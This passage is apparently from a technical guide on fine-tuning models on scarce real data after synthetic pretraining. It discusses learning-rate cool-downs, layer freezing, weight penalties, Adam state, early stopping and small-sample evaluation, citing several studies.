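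Kripner and Straka measured the effect in their chess simulator, which let them test each policy 1,000 times. One policy, trained at a constant learning rate on 10,000 simulated demonstrations, succeeded in 29% of trials. After a cool-down over the last tenth of the run, it succeeded in 60%. Part of the gain came from the extra updates, since the same number of updates at the constant rate gave 49%. Averaging the weights over those updates, which also cancels out the bouncing, gave 57%. Differences between checkpoints compared without a cool-down may therefore reflect how unsettled they are.

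But a cooled-down checkpoint can be a worse start for further training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on web text with either a constant or a falling learning rate. The constant-rate models had a higher loss at the end of pretraining, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions, they scored higher than the best falling-rate models, by 0.3 points at one billion parameters and 1.1 points at eight billion. The team tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each model. They suggest that a cool-down leads into a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. This resembles the fragility that Springer and colleagues found in overtrained models.

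It therefore makes sense to keep two copies of each checkpoint, a cooled-down one to evaluate and an uncooled one to continue training from. The advantage of the uncooled copy is less certain after a synthetic phase. Kripner and Straka started their real-arm training from a cooled-down policy, and that policy still helped a great deal.

### Which layers to update

Freezing a layer preserves what it learned from synthetic data, including any faults. In *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, Hennicke and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that contain these faults. They divided a ResNet-50 into 18 layers and trained it on Stable Diffusion images of 100 ImageNet classes. They then froze the first layers, randomly reinitialized the rest and trained those on real photographs.

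Freezing the first 16 layers after synthetic training left accuracy only 3.5 points below that of a network trained entirely on real photographs. Freezing the 17th as well lowered accuracy by another 11.3 points. The training loss also rose, so the cause was probably unsuitable features rather than overfitting. The reverse experiment gave a consistent result. Taking the first 14 layers from a network trained on real photographs raised the accuracy of a synthetic-trained network by at most 2 points, while layers 15 to 17 added 18.4 points.

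The early layers also reduced the need for real data. When Hennicke and colleagues retrained the last two layers on an eighth of the photographs, accuracy was about 7 points below that of the network trained on all of them. Training a whole network from scratch on the same eighth lowered accuracy by 20 points. These experiments show that the early layers trained on synthetic data are good enough to keep, but not that freezing them is better than letting them adapt.

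Several other studies compared updating only the output end of a network with updating all of it. Vanherle, Moonen and colleagues (2022) trained a detector for metal parts in *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data*. Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) used 51 real data sets to adapt TabPFN-3, a successor to the tabular model TabPFN, in *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*.

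| Study | Output end only | All layers | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 53.6% | 90.5% | ankle grades correct to within half a point |
| Vanherle and colleagues | 71.5 | 81.3 | detection score |
| *UnrealEvent* | 0.481 | 0.496 | detection score |
| Ning and colleagues | 0.07% | 0.64% | average reduction in error |

Updating all layers did better each time, although the second row is indirect evidence because Vanherle and colleagues were training on synthetic images, starting from weights trained on real photographs. In the event-camera study, the difference between the two methods is within the variation between seeds. But the fully updated detector roughly matched the one trained only on real data, and the frozen one did slightly worse.

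Partial updates can still be useful. In *Simulation-to-Real First-Break Segmentation for Efficient Inversion in Musculoskeletal Ultrasound Tomography* (2026), retraining only a network's decoder, its output half, on a little real data substantially reduced errors in timing ultrasound signals. Retraining a different part is sometimes better. Ning and colleagues cut the error by an average of 0.60% by updating only three blocks in the middle of TabPFN-3, about a ninth of its weights. Learning just 12,672 multipliers that adjust how the model's attention layers compare pieces of data cut it by 0.73%. These averages hide large differences between data sets. Full fine-tuning lowered the error by only 0.10% on the median data set and by 5.9% on the best one.

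Letting all the layers change also makes it possible for counterexamples in the real data to remove a planted cue like the yellow square.

### Training the output layer first

A new output layer starts with random weights, and training through them can damage good features in the layers below. Suppose the network multiplies its input by u and the result by v, and the correct output equals the input. Pretraining on synthetic data has already set u to 1, and v starts at −0.5. For an input of 1, the output is −0.5 and the error is −1.5. The gradient for u is the error times v, or 0.75, so the first step reduces u even though it was already correct.

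A common remedy is to freeze the lower layers, train the output layer, and then update all the layers. In the example, v first rises to 1, which brings the error to zero, so u doesn't change. In a larger network, the early disturbance mostly affects features that the real examples use. Features for rarer inputs stay as they were, and the new output layer may no longer suit them. A 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues, cited by Kotha and Liang, found that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and harm performance on unfamiliar inputs.

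The remedy matters less if the simulator's labels mean the same as the real ones, because the output layer is then already trained. Vanherle and colleagues used a related order, training only the output end of a detector on synthetic images and then updating the whole detector on real ones. They got good results but didn't compare this order with updating everything from the start.

### Penalising distance from the starting weights

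A penalty lets every layer move but makes large movements costly. Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-TabPFN*, added this term to the loss:

(α/2)‖w − w₀‖²

Here w₀ stands for the weights at the end of the synthetic phase, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is easiest to see along one direction of a linear model. If the curvature is h and the real data alone would give the weight ŵ, training with the penalty ends at

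(hŵ + αw₀)/(h + α)

With α = 0.1, the weights move 91% of the way from w₀ to ŵ along a steep direction with curvature 1, but only 9% along a shallow one with curvature 0.01. Stopping early has almost the same effect. In the earlier example with these two curvatures, 20 steps moved the steep weight practically all the way and the shallow weight 10%. Both methods fit the weights to the real data where those data are most informative and keep them close to their synthetic-phase values elsewhere. They therefore preserve features that the real set is too small to teach, along with errors that it is too small to correct.

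Garg and colleagues continued training TabPFN v2 on 71 real tables, with α = 0.003 and a very low learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. On 29 other tables, the average AUROC, rescaled so that the best method on each table scores 1, rose from 0.954 to 0.976. The comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

Kotha and Liang found more direct support in a simulated regression with 400 dimensions, where a tuned penalty on the change from the pretrained solution gave a lower error than the best amount of replay. Ordinary weight decay helped little in their language models, but it pulls weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values, so it doesn't test the same idea.

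### Learning rate and schedule

Standard fine-tuning uses a separate learning-rate schedule for each phase, so the rate falls to nearly zero during pretraining, rises again when fine-tuning starts, and then falls once more. Kotha and Liang compared this with a single schedule that kept the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only over the last 10%. In both cases, the target data came at the very end.

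Standard fine-tuning would have needed 2.77 times as much target data to match the single schedule on instructions, 6.37 times as much on mathematics and 9.92 times as much on code. The first phase used ordinary web text, so these numbers may not carry over to a first phase that uses synthetic data.

Kotha and Liang suggest that the gain comes from not warming up the learning rate again and from keeping the optimiser state. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, stores two running averages for every weight. One, m, is the average of recent gradients, and the other, v, is the average of their squares. Each step is then

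w ← w − γm/√v

Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of the weight's squared gradients, so the steps are a suitable size whatever the scale of the gradients. Standard fine-tuning discards both v and the running average of the gradients themselves, so the first steps rely on estimates from only a few batches. This matters little in a long run. But Kotha and Liang's whole target set fitted into about one batch, so 64 passes through it gave only about 64 updates, and a few poor ones made up a large share of the total.

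The experiments didn't test the two explanations separately, and the single-schedule runs also had a higher peak learning rate in the first phase. Another result in the paper suggests that the timing of the learning-rate drop matters most. For mathematics, lowering the rate only over the last 10% of the run was 28 times as data-efficient as lowering it throughout. By that measure, a single schedule with a slow decline would be about a fifth as data-efficient as standard fine-tuning.

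The likely reason is how high the learning rate still was when the target data were introduced. With 32 of about 1,000 updates left, a rate that falls steadily from the start is down to 3% of its peak, while one that starts falling in the last tenth of training is still at 31%. Training should introduce the real data while the rate is high enough for the network to learn from them, and should finish the cool-down on those data.

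People who download a language model usually get only a checkpoint saved after the learning rate was lowered, without the optimiser state. Kotha and Liang ask developers to release earlier checkpoints with their optimiser states. A team that generates its own synthetic data normally runs the first phase too, so it can save an earlier checkpoint and its optimiser state.

Keeping the optimizer state after a synthetic phase isn't always safe, because real gradients may differ in size from synthetic ones. Suppose a weight's synthetic gradients averaged zero with a typical size of 1, and its real gradients are steadily 10. With Adam's default settings, v (the running average of squared gradients) adapts slowly, so the tenth real update is about 4.6 times the normal size. A fresh state would give steps of normal size. Keeping and resetting the state are both worth trying, with a short warm-up if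 the first real updates make the loss jump.

The right peak learning rate depends on how much of the network is being trained. Vanherle and colleagues trained their whole detector on real images at a tenth of the rate they had used on synthetic ones. Ning and colleagues got their best results with TabPFN-3 at a rate of 10⁻⁶ when training all the weights and 3 × 10⁻² when training only the 12,672 multipliers.

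The choice may determine whether full fine-tuning works at all. *TabTune* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning severely degraded TabICL, another model for tables, and attributes this to overfitting and the loss of what the model had learned in pretraining. Ning and colleagues found that full fine-tuning improved a newer version of TabICL at all five learning rates they tried. Their procedure also restored the pretrained weights whenever fine-tuning didn't improve performance on validation data, which prevents most of the harm.

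### How many passes, and when to stop

With each pass through the real data, the network can further correct slow directions, but it can also memorise the examples. Kotha and Liang could repeat their target data about 64 times in standard fine-tuning before the loss on new examples rose, but only 32 times with the single schedule. A small real dataset may need many passes to reach the minimum number of updates, which was about 4,000 in the chess simulator.

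Fine-tuning on real data can keep helping after the model has forgotten the synthetic task, so forgetting is no reason to stop. In *Frozen in Time*, Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) trained a large physics model on simulated water flow around a cylinder and then on laboratory measurements of the same flow. The model lost its skill on the simulated flow within 20 epochs, but its predictions of the real flow were still improving at epoch 100.

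More passes over the real data also can't fix a faulty set-up. When Mian and colleagues scaled each input by its own average strength, their model failed completely on the real flow. After 40 epochs it predicted a flow that barely changed over time, with no vortices breaking away behind the cylinder. They solved the problem by scaling all inputs by one figure for the whole data set, which preserves differences in strength between flows.

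Ning and colleagues used standard early stopping, ending training after eight epochs without improvement on validation data or after 30 epochs in total. They also included the untouched pretrained model as a candidate, and it was the best one in 36% of the full fine-tuning runs. Including it requires no extra training and protects against cases where fine-tuning on real data makes the model worse.

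But validation loss can be a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint. Kripner and Straka trained one policy in simulation on 100 demonstrations. Its validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when it never succeeded. By the end of training, after roughly 100 passes through the data, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%. The average error of the predicted movements was no better a guide. At about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 mm for all five training set sizes, while success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

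These figures come from simulation, with one training run per setting. The problem should be just as serious on a physical arm, because the loss measures how closely a policy imitates held-out demonstrations. A movement can differ from the demonstrator's and still work, while a grasp that is a few millimetres off barely changes the average error but topples the piece. The problem is milder for classifiers, whose loss can rise simply because they become more confident in a few wrong answers. It is best to choose by the measure that matters in use, as far as the real data allow.

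### Dividing a very small real set

Real examples are needed to train the network, to choose between settings, and to test the final choice. Examples used for training or for choosing settings can't also provide a fair test. Related examples should also be kept in the same part of the split. If photographs of one scene are in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by remembering the scene. Vanherle and colleagues kept all images of a scene in the same part, so that their detector was tested on unseen scenes. With medical images, the same would apply to all images of a patient.

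Suppose a project has sixty photographs, five from each of twelve scenes. One reasonable plan is:

1. Set aside three scenes (15 photographs) for the final test.
2. Divide the other nine into three groups of three. For each setting, train on two groups and validate on the third, then rotate until every group has served once.
3. Choose the setting and the number of updates with the best average over the three rotations.
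4. Train once more on all nine scenes with those choices, and run the test once.

The rotation, called cross-validation, uses all 45 photographs for both training and selection. The final run has no photographs left for deciding when to stop, so step 3 also fixes the number of updates. The real-only baseline needs the same procedure and the same number of tries.

The test will still be imprecise. If the network gets 12 of the 15 photographs right, it scores 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 93%. The true uncertainty is larger, because five photographs of one scene are not five independent tests. A project can narrow the range by rotating the test scenes too and repeating the whole procedure each time. The result then describes the training method rather than one network.

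Robot trials have the same problem. The best policy on the real chess arm succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, a success rate of 72% with an interval from 52% to 86%. A hundred trials at the same success rate would narrow the interval to 63–80%.

Using the same trials to choose a checkpoint and to report its success rate biases that rate upward. If five checkpoints each succeed half the time and each gets 25 trials, the highest score will be about 62% on average, purely by luck. Testing the winner on a fresh set of trials removes this bias. If there is time for only 50 trials, it is better to compare two candidates with 12 or 13 each and keep 25 for the winner than to spread all 50 over five candidates and report the highest score.
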